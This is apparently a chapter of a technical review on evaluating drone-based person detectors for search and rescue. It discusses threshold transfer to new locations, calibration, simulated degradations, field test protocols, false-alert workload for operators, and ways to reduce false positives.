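Venkat and Anjali tested YOLO11n on unseen locations in HERIDAL after removing the duplicates. They divided 15 locations into three groups and tested on each group in turn, training on the others. Each time, they set the threshold on one further location kept out of training. The table gives the results of two runs with the same method.

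| Target, false positives per frame | Run | Reached at the test locations | Overshoot | People found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Earlier | 1.70 | 3.4 times | 52.6% |
| 0.5 | Later | 0.87 | 1.7 times | 45.1% |
| 1.0 | Earlier | 3.08 | 3.1 times | 59.0% |
| 1.0 | Later | 1.68 | 1.7 times | 53.1% |

The detector exceeded its target every time. The runs differed only in the machine and software versions, yet one overshot by about twice as much as the other, so a single trial gives only a rough idea of what to expect. Each threshold also came from a single location. If that location has few person-shaped rocks, the threshold will be too low for most other places.

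Exceeding the false-positive target makes recall look better than it is, because a low threshold lets through more people along with more rocks. In a secondary analysis, Venkat and Anjali calculated that YOLO11n would have found 36.9% of people at the test locations at exactly 0.5 false positives per frame, compared with the 45.1% it found while exceeding that target.

On HIT-UAV, the same type of detector came closer to its target of 0.1 false positives per frame, producing 0.14. The threshold there came from roughly eight recordings, which may have made it steadier, but the two collections differ too much to be sure.

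Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied threshold transfer for detectors that find cars in LiDAR (laser-scanner) data. They list four changes that can push a frozen threshold over its limit, and all four could happen to a person detector:

- Correct and wrong boxes get more similar scores, for example because the new rocks look more like people.
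- Wrong boxes make up a larger share of all boxes, for example because the slope has more rocks.
- All the scores move up or down together.
- The wrong boxes are spread differently over the frames.

The area under the ROC curve, a common measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct box ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. It reflects only the first of these changes. When Patel and Jung applied a threshold from clear weather to recordings made in rain, this measure rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, but the average share of wrong boxes per frame nearly doubled, from 9% to 17%. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

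A detector can have a good average precision (AP) at a new place even if its score threshold no longer works there. Extra false positives can lower AP, but AP depends only on how the boxes rank by score. If every score drops by 0.1, AP stays the same, but a fixed threshold will miss people whose scores have fallen below it.

The transferred thresholds that met Patel and Jung's limit of 1% wrong boxes per frame kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A threshold can meet any limit on false positives by rejecting nearly everything, so the false-positive rate has to be reported with the number of people found.

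### What a score of 0.8 means at the next site

Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the boxes scored around 0.8 are on people. Networks are often poorly calibrated after training, so developers fit a correction on labelled images. Temperature scaling adjusts one number to make all the scores more or less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases to the share of correct boxes at each score. Neither method moves a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one, so they don't help the detector tell rocks from hikers.

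Calibration makes a threshold easier to choose. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) derives the rule for the cheapest threshold. One keeps a box when

chance it is correct ÷ chance it is wrong ≥ cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss

If missing a person is 50 times as bad as checking a false box, the team should keep every box with at least a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being a person. According to the paper, the best threshold also changes with distance when the link between score and accuracy does. That could matter for drones, because in the swimmer photographs from the Finnish lake, scores fell as the camera climbed.

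A calibrated threshold can work well on images like those used to set it. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set thresholds on half of a test set and applied them to the other half. The thresholds met targets of 10%, 5% and 1% for missed fires and smoke overall, but not for images that showed only smoke. According to the paper, this performance depends on new images resembling the calibration images. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) likewise fitted its corrections on a random 70% of a dataset's validation images and tested them on the rest, so neither experiment tests a new site.

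When people are rarer, a box with the same score is less likely to be correct. Suppose 100 boxes score about 0.8 at the calibration site, 80 of them on people and 20 on rocks. The next site has the same rocks but a tenth as many people. The detector gives that score to 8 people and 20 rocks, so 29% of the boxes are correct.

A detector's score for the same person can also change with the background. Zhang and Su cut people out of HIT-UAV images in which they barely stood out from the ground and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, into images in which people usually stood out strongly. The people's scores were on average 0.15 higher than when they were pasted into another low-contrast image, over 44 cases. Moving people in the opposite direction lowered the score by an average of 0.11 over 36 cases. A drop of that size would take a person from 0.35 to 0.24, and a detector with a threshold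 of 0.3 would no longer report them.

For tiny people, calibration also depends heavily on what counts as correct. Zhang and Su looked at boxes that overlapped the true box by less than 0.5 and had no other person to match. They found that 83.8% of these boxes were close enough by a measure based on the distance between boxes. Their centres were typically 4.5 pixels off, on people about 22 pixels from corner to corner. All of these boxes are errors under the usual overlap rule, so calibrating to that rule gives scores that are too low for a search team.

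Adjusting the threshold to the conditions helps only a little. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran a small YOLO person detector on ground-level photographs with 17 kinds of simulated damage, including blur, noise and fog. The threshold with the best F1 (the score that combines precision and recall) fell from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. But a threshold fixed on clean images gave an average F1 of 0.641, and choosing the best threshold for every condition raised it only to 0.662.

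They also trained a small monitor to estimate the right threshold from a single unlabelled image, and it reached 0.660, mainly by lowering the threshold. Recall rose from 51% to 57%, while false positives more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. A search team might accept more false positives in exchange for higher recall, but this hardly fixes the detector.

One reason for the small gain may be that many missed objects have no low-scoring box to recover. *ContextShift* (2026) changed the backgrounds behind objects in ordinary photographs. Objects that detectors still found kept nearly the same high scores, but most of the lost ones had no sufficiently overlapping box at any score, so recalibration cannot recover them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar result for driving in fog, where recalibration improved the scores but the detector still placed its boxes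 less accurately.

### Nine simulated conditions

*AegisBench*, an unreviewed preprint of November 2026, tests person detectors on images from HERIDAL and SARD under nine simulated bad conditions, each at three severities. The detectors are Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, which is built on a transformer, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. Counting each severity separately and including the clean images, that makes 168 combinations of detector, dataset and condition.

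Each detector uses the threshold that gives the best F1 on clean validation images, and that threshold then stays fixed, as it would during a mission. The thresholds range from 0.30 for YOLOv11 on SARD to 0.99 for Faster R-CNN on HERIDAL.

The simulations follow simple optical models. For smoke and dust, each pixel becomes

new colour = clear colour × t + haze colour × (1 − t)

where t is the share of light that gets through. In the worst smoke t averages 0.25. The table gives the lowest and highest recall among the three detectors at the worst severity.

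| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Glare from water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Muddy water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Standing water | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Firelight and haze | 9–40% | 10–41% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The table understates the effect of glare because it leaves out false positives. On the 862 SARD test images, glare raised Faster R-CNN's false positives from 33 to 655 and lowered its precision from 0.967 to 0.513. About half of its boxes were wrong, even though all of them had scored above its threshold of 0.96. *AegisBench* does not report what the false boxes were on. The glare simulation scatters bright patches with soft edges across the image, so patches the size of a person are a likely cause.

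Simulated rain barely affected results on SARD but reduced them almost to zero on HERIDAL, probably because the simulation makes streaks and blur longer on larger images. The worst motion blur smears each point over 100 pixels in a HERIDAL photograph but only 16 in a SARD frame. Most people are a similar size in pixels in both test sets, so the blur in HERIDAL can be longer than the person. The result is therefore not evidence that rain is worse for high-flying drones, but it shows why figures for rain or blur should be reported with the size of the people in pixels.

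A simple measure of image quality would not have predicted the results either. The worst smoke and the worst dust left almost the same contrast in the images, but on SARD, YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in smoke and 6% in dust.

The split behind the SARD figures may be flawed. The copy that *AegisBench* uses has 5,755 images, although the original collection has 1,981. Images that share part of a filename were kept in the same set to avoid leakage. But according to *AegisBench*, the shared part may be a frame counter that the uploaders reused. If so, consecutive frames have different names and could still be on opposite sides of the split, which would raise the clean scores and probably some of the others.

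### Darkness

Low light had the most severe effect. The three severities remove 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops of light, and each stop removed halves the light. The darkest leaves about 4.5% of the light, which *AegisBench* compares to dim dusk. At that level, none of the detectors found anyone in either dataset.

Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because AP50, which covers every threshold, was at most 0.010 at the darkest level. Two more YOLOv11 detectors, trained on SARD from different random starts, also had zero recall there, so the failure was not due to chance in training.

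At the mildest level of darkening, 1.6 stops less light, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR found none. All three received the same darkened photographs, so the difference comes from the detectors. At this level, the images still contained enough information to detect some of the people.

*AegisBench* then tried extra training on SARD. The training set included a second copy of every image, darkened to one of the two milder levels, but no images at the darkest level. The table shows recall at the darkest level and the average change in recall across the 24 other combinations of condition and severity.

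| Detector | Darkest level, before | Darkest level, after | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0.12 | +0.04 |
| RT-DETR | 0 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| YOLOv11 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.02 |

So the failure came partly from a gap in training-data coverage. But the best of the three would still miss four people in five, and RT-DETR lost more than 3 points in 17 of the 24 other cases.

The gain did not carry over to real darkness. *AegisBench* ran the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on the 300 darkest images from one of VisDrone's test sets. The detector found 2 of 759 people before the extra training and 4 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

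These night images don't represent a search well, because they show lit city streets and their people differ in size and setting from those in SARD. Nobody ran the detector on the same streets by day. It might have missed most of those people in daylight too, and darkness would then explain only part of the failure.

The simulated conditions increase in severity in steady steps, but *AegisBench* did not match those steps to measurements from real disasters. It applies one condition at a time, while a flood at night combines several. It also places simulated glare in a random pattern, including on dry hillsides. Failing such a test is a good reason not to deploy a detector until someone has tried it in the real condition, but passing is much weaker evidence that the detector will work there.

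Darkness is especially risky because a frame in which the detector has missed everyone looks the same to the operator as a frame of empty ground. When *AegisBench* compared boxes on the same people in the original and degraded images, the surviving boxes mostly stayed in place and the rest disappeared. The paper suggests measuring light levels from the aircraft and warning the operator when it is too dark for the detector to work, which would cost little.

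### A test before the first search

A team that wants its own estimate can get one from a few days of flying.

1. **Divide the images by place.** Put every flight over one place into the same set, whatever the date. Then use checksums and fingerprints to look for copies that have strayed across.
2. **Choose places like those the team expects to search.** Keep at least three for setting the threshold and use different ones for testing. None of them may supply training images.
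3. **Film each place twice,** once empty and once with volunteers at recorded positions. Use the height, camera angle and speed planned for searches.
4. **Set the threshold on all the validation places.** Work out the threshold that each place would need, then take the highest of them. This reduces the risk of too many false positives at a new place, at some cost in recall. Pooling the frames instead would let a quiet meadow hide a noisy scree slope.
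5. **Freeze the whole set-up.** A change in input size, tiling or flying height can shift the scores as much as a new place does.
6. **Count each test place separately,** and look at the worst one as well as the average.
7. **Repeat the flights in the conditions the team may face,** such as dusk, haze and light rain. Simulated conditions can help to decide which of these to fly first.

The number of places matters more than the number of frames. Patel and Jung compared a frozen threshold against a limit 240 times. They got a clear result in 168 of these comparisons when they treated every frame as independent evidence, but in only 5 when they counted each recording once, which is necessary because neighbouring frames are similar.

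They also give the smallest number of independent tests, all without a failure, that can support a claim at 95% confidence:

number of tests ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − highest acceptable failure rate)

To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate would exceed its target at fewer than one new place in ten, a team needs to test the threshold at 29 places without a failure. For fewer than one in a hundred, it needs 299 places. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) makes the same point about factory inspection, where 150 images of normal products are too few to guarantee a 1% false positive rate at that confidence.

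Few teams can film 29 places. Testing at five can reveal a bad detector, but it can't show that a detector is good, because even if the threshold holds at all five, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

A test with only a few volunteers gives an imprecise estimate of recall. If the detector finds 24 of 30 volunteers, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

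In the first few minutes of a search, the team can repeat a small part of the test by filming a searcher lying at a known position and a stretch of ground known to be empty. If the detector does not box the searcher, it is unlikely to be of use in that light or at that height. The empty ground gives an early estimate of the false positives. Venkat and Anjali plan to test whether resetting the detection threshold on such frames works better than keeping it fixed, but they have no results yet. Empty frames show only how many false boxes a threshold lets through, so the team also needs frames of the searcher to notice when a higher threshold starts to miss people.

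### What a test report should contain

*AegisBench* proposes a minimum report for search detectors, covering the first, third, fourth and last rows below. The other two rows cover empty ground and held-out locations.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Recall and precision in each condition, at the threshold used in flight | Under glare, Faster R-CNN still found 63% of people on SARD, but half of its boxes were wrong |
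| False positives per frame on empty ground | Precision depends on how many people the test images contain, and most search frames contain none |
| A threshold-free measure such as AP50 | It can show whether a lower threshold might recover the missing people |
| Image size, and the size of people in pixels | The same rain setting left recall at 78–86% on one dataset and below 6% on the other |
| Results for each held-out location, and how the team divided the images | YOLO11n exceeded its false positive target by 1.7 to 3.4 times at new locations |
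| The effect of any fix on the other conditions and on real images | Training for darkness made RT-DETR worse in most other conditions |

A buyer who receives only an AP50 from a supplier can first ask for the list of test locations and the threshold used in the demonstration video. The buyer can then fly the same set-up over a hillside they choose and count the boxes the detector draws.

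## Estimating how many false alerts an operator will get

In a real search, almost no frames contain a person, and the same rock can appear in many frames, so a team cannot work out how many reviewers it needs just by counting the boxes from a test flight.

### Errors per position and per frame

The small thermal network that Venkat and Anjali built computes about 20,000 scores per frame, and they set a target of 0.1 false positives per frame. The error rate this allows is

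0.1 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 200,000 positions

Larger frames make the same target harder to meet. If a network scores every fourth pixel of a 4K video frame horizontally and vertically, it computes about 518,000 scores per frame, so a target of 0.1 false positives per frame allows one error in 5.2 million scores.

These figures only show the scale of the task, because high scores at neighbouring positions on one rock usually produce a single box. A team should therefore measure false positives per frame and multiply by the number of frames. At two frames per second, a 20-minute flight produces 2,400 frames, so even a detector that meets the target draws 240 false boxes.

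### How precision falls when people are rare

Precision depends on how often people appear:

precision = true detections per frame ÷ (true detections per frame + false positives per frame)

On HERIDAL locations kept out of training, Venkat and Anjali's best system found 53.7% of people at 0.64 false positives per frame, above the target of 0.5. The system combined YOLO11n with a second network that re-scored its 16 best candidates. The 1,582 frames contained 3,091 people, or about 1.95 per frame. The table keeps the recall and false positive rate fixed and changes only how often people appear.

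| People per frame | True detections per frame | Precision | False positives per true detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95, as in HERIDAL | 1.05 | 62% | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10 frames | 0.054 | 7.7% | 12 |
| 1 in 100 frames | 0.0054 | 0.8% | 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 frames | 0.00054 | 0.08% | 1,200 |

The last row is realistic for a search. A HERIDAL photograph covers about 80 by 60 m of ground. If a drone flies along the short side of that frame at 5 m/s, a person stays in view for 12 seconds, or 24 frames at two per second. If the drone passes only one person in a flight of 3 hours and 20 minutes, or 24,000 frames, one frame in 1,000 shows a person. For half of its boxes to be correct, the detector could draw only one false box in about 1,900 frames.

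The table assumes that false positives are as frequent in frames without people as in HERIDAL's frames, which all contain at least one person. Nearly all of each HERIDAL photograph is background, but the people who staged the scenes chose the locations, and a search flight may cross rockier or smoother ground.

Staged searches show a similar drop in precision. For *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (2020), Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues placed volunteers where lost people might be in rocky parts of Herzegovina and photographed the area from 50 m. Of the 203 images from four of these missions, 180 contained nobody. The detector found 28 of the 31 people but also drew 370 false boxes, so its precision was 7%. On only the 23 images with people, its precision would have been about 40% if it had still drawn 1.8 false boxes per image.

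People still appeared in one image in nine, much more often than in most searches. The number of false boxes also depended on the ground. The detector drew 1.4 per image at Jastrebinka and 2.4 at Stolac, which had rocks, low vegetation and shadows.

### Why average precision hides the problem

Average precision (AP) also falls when a test includes empty frames, but usually by much less than precision at the operator's threshold does. In the earlier example, which had ten people and 12 boxes, the 5th, 8th, 10th and 11th boxes were false. AP was 0.71, and precision with all 12 boxes was 67%.

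Suppose the test had used ten times as much ground with the same ten people, and each false box became ten boxes with the same score. Precision with all the boxes would drop to 8/48, or 17%, while AP would drop only to

AP = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/15 + 6/16 + 7/27 + 8/48) / 10 ≈ 0.51

With a thousand times as much ground, precision would fall to 0.2%, but AP would still be 0.40 because the four highest-scoring people rank above every false box and contribute 0.4 however many false boxes rank below them. In practice, that much extra ground would probably contain a few rocks that score higher than these people, which would lower AP.

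Most test sets contain too few images without people for false alerts on those images to noticeably lower the published average precision (AP). An operator would need to know how many rocks the detector scores above the alert threshold per hour of flying.

Test sets can leave out empty images even when a team has plenty of them. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, flew drones over a Croatian mountain where 78 volunteers were walking. Most of their images contained no people, but they validated the detector only on 512-pixel tiles cut from images with people in them. They argue that most of those tiles are empty and can stand in for the empty images. The empty tiles can reveal some false alerts, but people are still far more common in the test than in the images from the flights, and the background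 comes only from places where people were.

Dumenčić and colleagues mainly report recall, which they also use to calculate how thoroughly a drone has searched an area. That calculation ignores false positives, so a detector that boxed every bush as a person could still appear to search thoroughly. Their confusion matrices don't show how many false alerts there were either, because they give errors as percentages. "Person" is the only class, so every false box falls in the same cell, which shows 100% whether there are three false boxes or 3,000.

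### From boxes per minute to false alerts

At two frames per second, 0.64 false positives per frame comes to

0.64 × 2 × 60 ≈ 77 false positives per minute

for each drone. Venkat and Anjali make this calculation and warn that it does not count separate alerts, because one object can repeat across frames. Merging by position on the ground removes most repeats. For a camera pointing straight down,

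object's position = drone's position + distance from image centre in pixels × ground sampling distance

The same formula works both along and across the flight path. The table shows five boxes near the middle of the flight path, at 2 cm of ground per pixel and a flight speed of 5 m/s.

| Time | Drone's position | Box ahead of image centre | Object's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.0 m | 1,000 px = 20.0 m | 20.0 m |
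| 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 880 px = 17.6 m | 20.1 m |
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m | 740 px = 14.8 m | 19.8 m |
| 1.0 s | 5.0 m | 1,400 px = 28.0 m | 33.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 7.5 m | 1,280 px = 25.6 m | 33.1 m |

With a merging distance of 5 m, the first three boxes become one alert and the last two another. The distance has to allow for errors in the drone's position, camera angle and height. At a height of 50 m, an unnoticed tilt of 2 degrees moves the calculated position by about 1.7 m. If the program uses a height of 50 m but the ground is 60 m below, it places a rock 24 m ahead of the drone at only 20 m. After the drone has passed over the rock, the error is in the opposite direction, so the same rock appears at two positions 8 m apart.

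With a large merging distance, someone lying 3 m from a boulder may become part of the boulder's alert, and an operator who sees only a tight crop of the boulder will dismiss both. A crop wide enough to show everything within the merging distance avoids this. At 2 cm per pixel and a merging distance of 5 m, the crop would be about 500 pixels wide.

Merging repeated detections removes the most alerts when the detector boxes the same object in every frame. If it boxes each rock in all 24 frames where the rock appears, 77 false positives per minute merge into about three alerts, but if it boxes each rock only once, the operator gets all 77. HERIDAL consists of still photographs, so the true number between 3 and 77 can't be determined from these results. The calculations below use the most optimistic figure, 3.2 alerts per minute.

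At that rate, the flight of 3 hours and 20 minutes would produce 640 false alerts instead of about 15,400 false boxes. But each alert would still be very unlikely to show the missing person. Merging improves those odds much less than it reduces the work, because the person's boxes also merge into one alert.

Recall also means something different when the same person appears in several images, because the detector needs to box them in only one. Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues counted people this way in ten test flights with SARUAV, a Polish search program, which found 67 of 70 (*First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*). Recall for a single image would probably be lower.

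### False alerts counted in the field

Niedzielski and colleagues also give counts from a real search in June 2021, when a Polish mountain rescue service used SARUAV to look for a 65-year-old man, who was found alive. The program puts pins on a map and lists the matching image files under each location, so the analyst can check an object once instead of in every image.

Over four flights lasting 112 minutes, the drone took 782 photographs of about 90 hectares, and the program produced 81 hits. If each hit was one pin, 80 were false, which is about 0.9 per hectare and 0.7 per minute of flying. The rate ranged from 0.3 hits per hectare on one flight to 3.2 on the flight when the drone photographed the man, so the average is a poor guide to how many alerts an operator will get in the busiest hour. Three of the five people who wrote the study, including Niedzielski, work for the company that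 makes SARUAV.

The HERIDAL result gives a similar density, 1.3 false positives per hectare (0.64 per 0.48-hectare photograph), if each one is a separate object that the detector boxes consistently. The detectors and landscapes differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Alerts per hectare is still a convenient unit for planning because, unlike boxes per minute, it depends little on the frame rate or on how much the photographs overlap.

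False alerts can be much rarer in a slower search. Venkat and Anjali cite 17 field experiments in which a thermal drone flew over forest at about 35 m and 1 m/s. It found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert.

Other projects report false alerts in units that are harder to compare. In *Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data* (2023), 28.6% of the test flights in one mode reported a victim at a false location, but that percentage doesn't show how many false locations each of those flights reported. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which tested drones looking for incidents such as wildfires and oil spills, reports a median of 37 frames sent to the operator per mission. Several of those frames may show the same thing. Median precision ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills, but these missions had an incident to find, so precision would be lower on routine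 patrols.

### How long the checking takes

Whether a detector saves time depends on how long people take to inspect the photographs without it. Gotovac and colleagues say members of the Croatian mountain rescue service take 5 to 45 seconds per photograph. A search day produces more than 2,000 photographs, or between 3 and 25 hours of inspection.

*Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) timed online workers as they looked for a person in more than 5,000 aerial images. From the results for a height of 30 m, it estimates that an operator would need 18 seconds to scan 2,500 m², or 72 seconds per hectare. The workers knew that every image contained someone. A searcher has to decide when to give up on an empty image, which could take more or less time.

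Checking one alert takes seconds. The Polish analysts checked 81 hits in 6 minutes and 17 seconds, or just under 5 seconds each. Gotovac and colleagues had 48 people inspect two missions with the detector's boxes and two without. A mission of about 50 images took 1,110 seconds with boxes and 1,495 without, about a quarter less time. With boxes, that is about 22 seconds per image or 11 seconds per box. This is longer than the Polish analysts took per hit because the participants were also supposed to look at the rest of each photograph.

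These times give a rough break-even point. If searching a hectare by eye takes 72 seconds, a detector saves time only when it produces fewer than about 14 alerts per hectare if each takes 5 seconds to check, or about six if each takes 11. The merged estimate from HERIDAL, 1.3 per hectare, is well below both limits. Without merging, the same rocks would produce about 32 boxes per hectare, and checking them would take longer than searching the photographs by eye.

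For a live feed, the number of alerts also limits how many drones one operator can watch. At 3.2 alerts per minute and 5 seconds per alert, one drone takes up 16 seconds of the operator's time every minute. Four drones would take up 64 seconds, so one operator could not keep up with them.

### Weighing a missed person against a false alert

Venkat and Anjali tested the same system with thresholds set for two false-positive targets. The table converts their results into workload, assuming 5 seconds per alert and the same optimistic merging as before. The search case covers the flight of 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the monitoring case covers one drone's worth of video, 24 hours a day.

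| | Target 0.5 | Target 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people found | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| False positives per frame | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| False alerts in the search | 640 | 1,150 |
| Checking time in the search | 53 minutes | 96 minutes |
| False alerts per day of monitoring | 4,600 | 8,300 |
| Checking time per day of monitoring | 6.4 hours | 11.5 hours |

For the search, the lower threshold adds 510 false alerts and raises the chance of finding the person by 7.9 percentage points, if the person is in the images. It is worth using when

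value of finding the person > extra false alerts × time to check one ÷ gain in the chance of finding them

Here the right-hand side is 510 × 5 seconds ÷ 0.079, or about 9 hours of checking. Almost any search team would agree that finding a lost hiker is worth more than that, and such a team should choose the lower threshold. The gain in recall was measured on single photographs and could be larger or smaller when the drone films the person many times.

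The same calculation gives a very different answer for monitoring. Suppose one intruder crosses the site every 30 days and is visible on one pass. The lower threshold adds about 153 hours of checking over those 30 days for the same gain of 7.9 points. Finding each additional intruder therefore takes about 1,900 hours of checking, roughly a year of full-time work. A border force or a site owner could reasonably choose the higher threshold and accept more misses, or decide that both settings require too much checking.

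A false positive rate that sounds low can be unworkable for continuous monitoring. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026), on detecting drones by sound, tests thresholds set to give false alarms in 1% of one-second windows. At that rate, a detector running all day would give 864 false alarms if the windows did not overlap.

How a team checks alerts can matter more than the threshold. The calculation above assumes that someone glances at a picture for each alert. According to DroneXL (2026), Fire and Rescue NSW, an Australian fire service, sets its threshold low and has the pilot fly over to check each alert. This gives a much better view, but if each visit took two minutes, checking the extra 510 false alerts in the example would take 17 hours of flying. With that many alerts, someone would have to screen the pictures first and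 send the drone only to the doubtful ones.

Time pressure also affects how low the threshold should be. Murphy and Manzini distinguish the official search, when the missing person may still be alive, from private searches after the authorities have stopped. Private searchers presume that the person is dead and can take longer over each image, so the extra false alerts from a very low threshold matter little to them. In an urgent search, an hour spent checking false alerts on rocks can delay the review of the alert that shows the missing person. Sorting recorded alerts by score reduces that risk, because reviewers see the most likely ones first and can work down the list for as long as time allows.

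That is harder with live video, where alerts arrive in the order of the flight. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) uses two score thresholds. An alert above the higher threshold stays until the operator has dealt with it. If an object passes only the lower one, the operator gets an alert that expires after a set time, while the drone scans around the object again. If the score then passes the higher threshold, the alert stays; otherwise, the drone drops it. Doubtful objects take up less of the operator's time this way, but each one takes extra flying time, and the alert for a person whose score stays low can disappear before anyone has looked at it.

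## Reducing false positives without losing people

Raising the threshold removes false positives, but it also makes the detector miss more people. A remedy is an improvement only if it leaves fewer false positives while the detector finds the same share of people, or finds more people with the same number of false positives. Comparing the detector before and after at one fixed threshold does not show this, because almost any change to a detector shifts its scores. If retraining lowers every score by 0.1, fewer rocks pass a threshold of 0.5, but raising the original detector's threshold to 0.6 would have given the same result.

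Comparing versions of the detector fairly means setting each one's threshold so that they all find the same share of volunteers, then counting the false positives on empty ground, as suggested earlier for resized frames.

### Hard negatives from empty ground

A hard negative is a training example that looks like a person but is labeled "background". Hard negatives are useful when the detector mistakes rocks and branches for people and the training images lack rocks and branches of that kind. Collecting them takes five steps.

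1. Fly over the search area, or similar ground nearby, when nobody is there. Use the planned height, camera angle and time of day.
2. Run the detector with a threshold well below the one the operators use, so that the collection includes rocks that only just escape a box at present.
3. Look at every box in the full frame. Label the clear mistakes as background and mark the doubtful ones "ignore", so that they count neither way in training.
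4. Mix the new images with the original training images and with images of volunteers on the same ground.
5. Retrain, set a new threshold, and test at places that supplied none of these images.

A detector learns much more from high-scoring mistakes than from random ground. For a background position with score p, the usual training error is −ln(1 − p), so a rock that scores 0.9 adds 22 times as much error as one that scores 0.1. The focal loss in its usual form multiplies the error by p², which raises the ratio to about 1,800. A detector trained with the focal loss already concentrates on the hardest background in its own images, so the gain from adding images of an empty flight must come from rocks it has not trained on.

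Checking false positives takes less time than drawing boxes around people. At 5 seconds each, someone can check 1,000 in under an hour and a half.

The evidence for this comes from the experiment by Wu and colleagues described earlier, where training on look-alike objects removed most of the false boxes on unfamiliar objects. But that experiment used ordinary photographs and driving scenes, where most objects appear much larger than a person does in drone footage. If a rock and a person look the same in the few pixels they cover, training can't lower the rock's score without lowering the person's too.

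### Teaching the detector to reject hidden people

Wrong labels are the more obvious danger. If a half-hidden person is mislabeled as a hard negative, the detector's correct high score counts as a large error, and retraining lowers that score.

Automatic collection of hard negatives often mislabels people as background. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) gathered hard negatives from ground-level video by looking for detections that flicker on and off between frames. A manual check of 328 of these detections from a pedestrian detector found that 244 were background, 21 were ambiguous, and 63, or about one in five, were people. Someone under a forest canopy is likely to flicker in the same way, because the drone sees them only through gaps.

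The images from the search in Japan show why step 3 needs a person. Some of the 1,377 images with high-scoring boxes may show searchers or even the missing hiker, so they can't be used as hard negatives for mountain forest without being checked.

Correct labels can also teach the detector to miss people. A pale stone under leaves may look almost the same as a shoulder under leaves, so training on a few hundred correctly labelled stones could teach the detector to ignore any pale patch there. Volunteers should therefore lie half hidden on the same ground during the same session, so that the training data includes both stones and people. The team should also report recall for hidden volunteers separately. If only 5 of 50 volunteer positions are under branches, the detector could go from finding all five to missing all five, and overall recall would fall only from 80% to 70%.

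### A second model that rechecks the best crops

Sometimes a patch has enough detail to tell a rock from a person, but the detector fails to use it. A second network can then recheck the detector's best candidates. It processes only a few crops, so it can use more computation on each, and it can run on a ground computer instead of the drone.

Venkat and Anjali tested this on HERIDAL with the 16 best candidates from each frame. They trained the second network on crops around YOLO11n's 32 highest-scoring points in each training frame, each labelled as a hit or a miss, and on extra crops of the people. Most of the background examples were therefore the detector's own mistakes. This is also hard-negative training, but it leaves the detector unchanged.

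The table gives results at locations kept out of training. The team set every threshold at another location, aiming for 0.5 false positives per frame.

| Boxes and scores | People found | False positives per frame |
|---|---|---|
| All YOLO11n boxes, YOLO11n's scores | 45.1% | 0.87 |
| 16 best boxes, YOLO11n's scores | 44.9% | 0.86 |
| Same 16 boxes, second network's scores | 53.7% | 0.64 |
| Same 16 boxes, second network trained on shuffled labels | 6.6% | 1.04 |

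Keeping only 16 boxes changed almost nothing at this threshold (first two rows), so the improvement in the third row comes from the new scores. As a control, shown in the last row, Venkat and Anjali trained an identical network for just as long on the same crops, but shuffled the "hit" and "miss" labels so that there was nothing useful to learn. Its poor result rules out cropping or a new threshold as the source of the gain.

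Recall rose by 8.8 percentage points, and false positives fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per frame. Repeatedly drawing random sets from the 15 test locations and recalculating these changes showed how much they depended on the choice of places. The 95% interval for the recall gain was 2.4 to 12.5 points. For the change in false positives, it was −0.75 to +0.30 per frame, so the drop could be chance. False positives fell at six locations and rose at five. About half the recall gain came from the one location that has 42% of the people.

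Venkat and Anjali chose this paired analysis after seeing the results, and they have run the experiment only once. Another analysis, also chosen afterwards, compares the two sets of scores at exactly 0.5 false positives per frame. At that rate, recall was 36.9% for YOLO11n alone and 49.7% with the second network. This comparison is more useful because it fixes the false-positive rate instead of relying on a transferred threshold.

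Added after their own, much smaller detector, the second network cut false positives from 1.92 to 0.80 per frame and left recall about the same (47.5% before and 46.7% after). Both outcomes can result from better scores, which let a team find more people or get fewer false positives, depending on the threshold it sets.

A second network cannot recover people who are missing from the list of detections it receives. All of YOLO11n's detections, however low their scores, matched 81% of the people, but the top 16 matched only 71%. A longer list would include some of the people the top 16 missed, but it would use more bandwidth.

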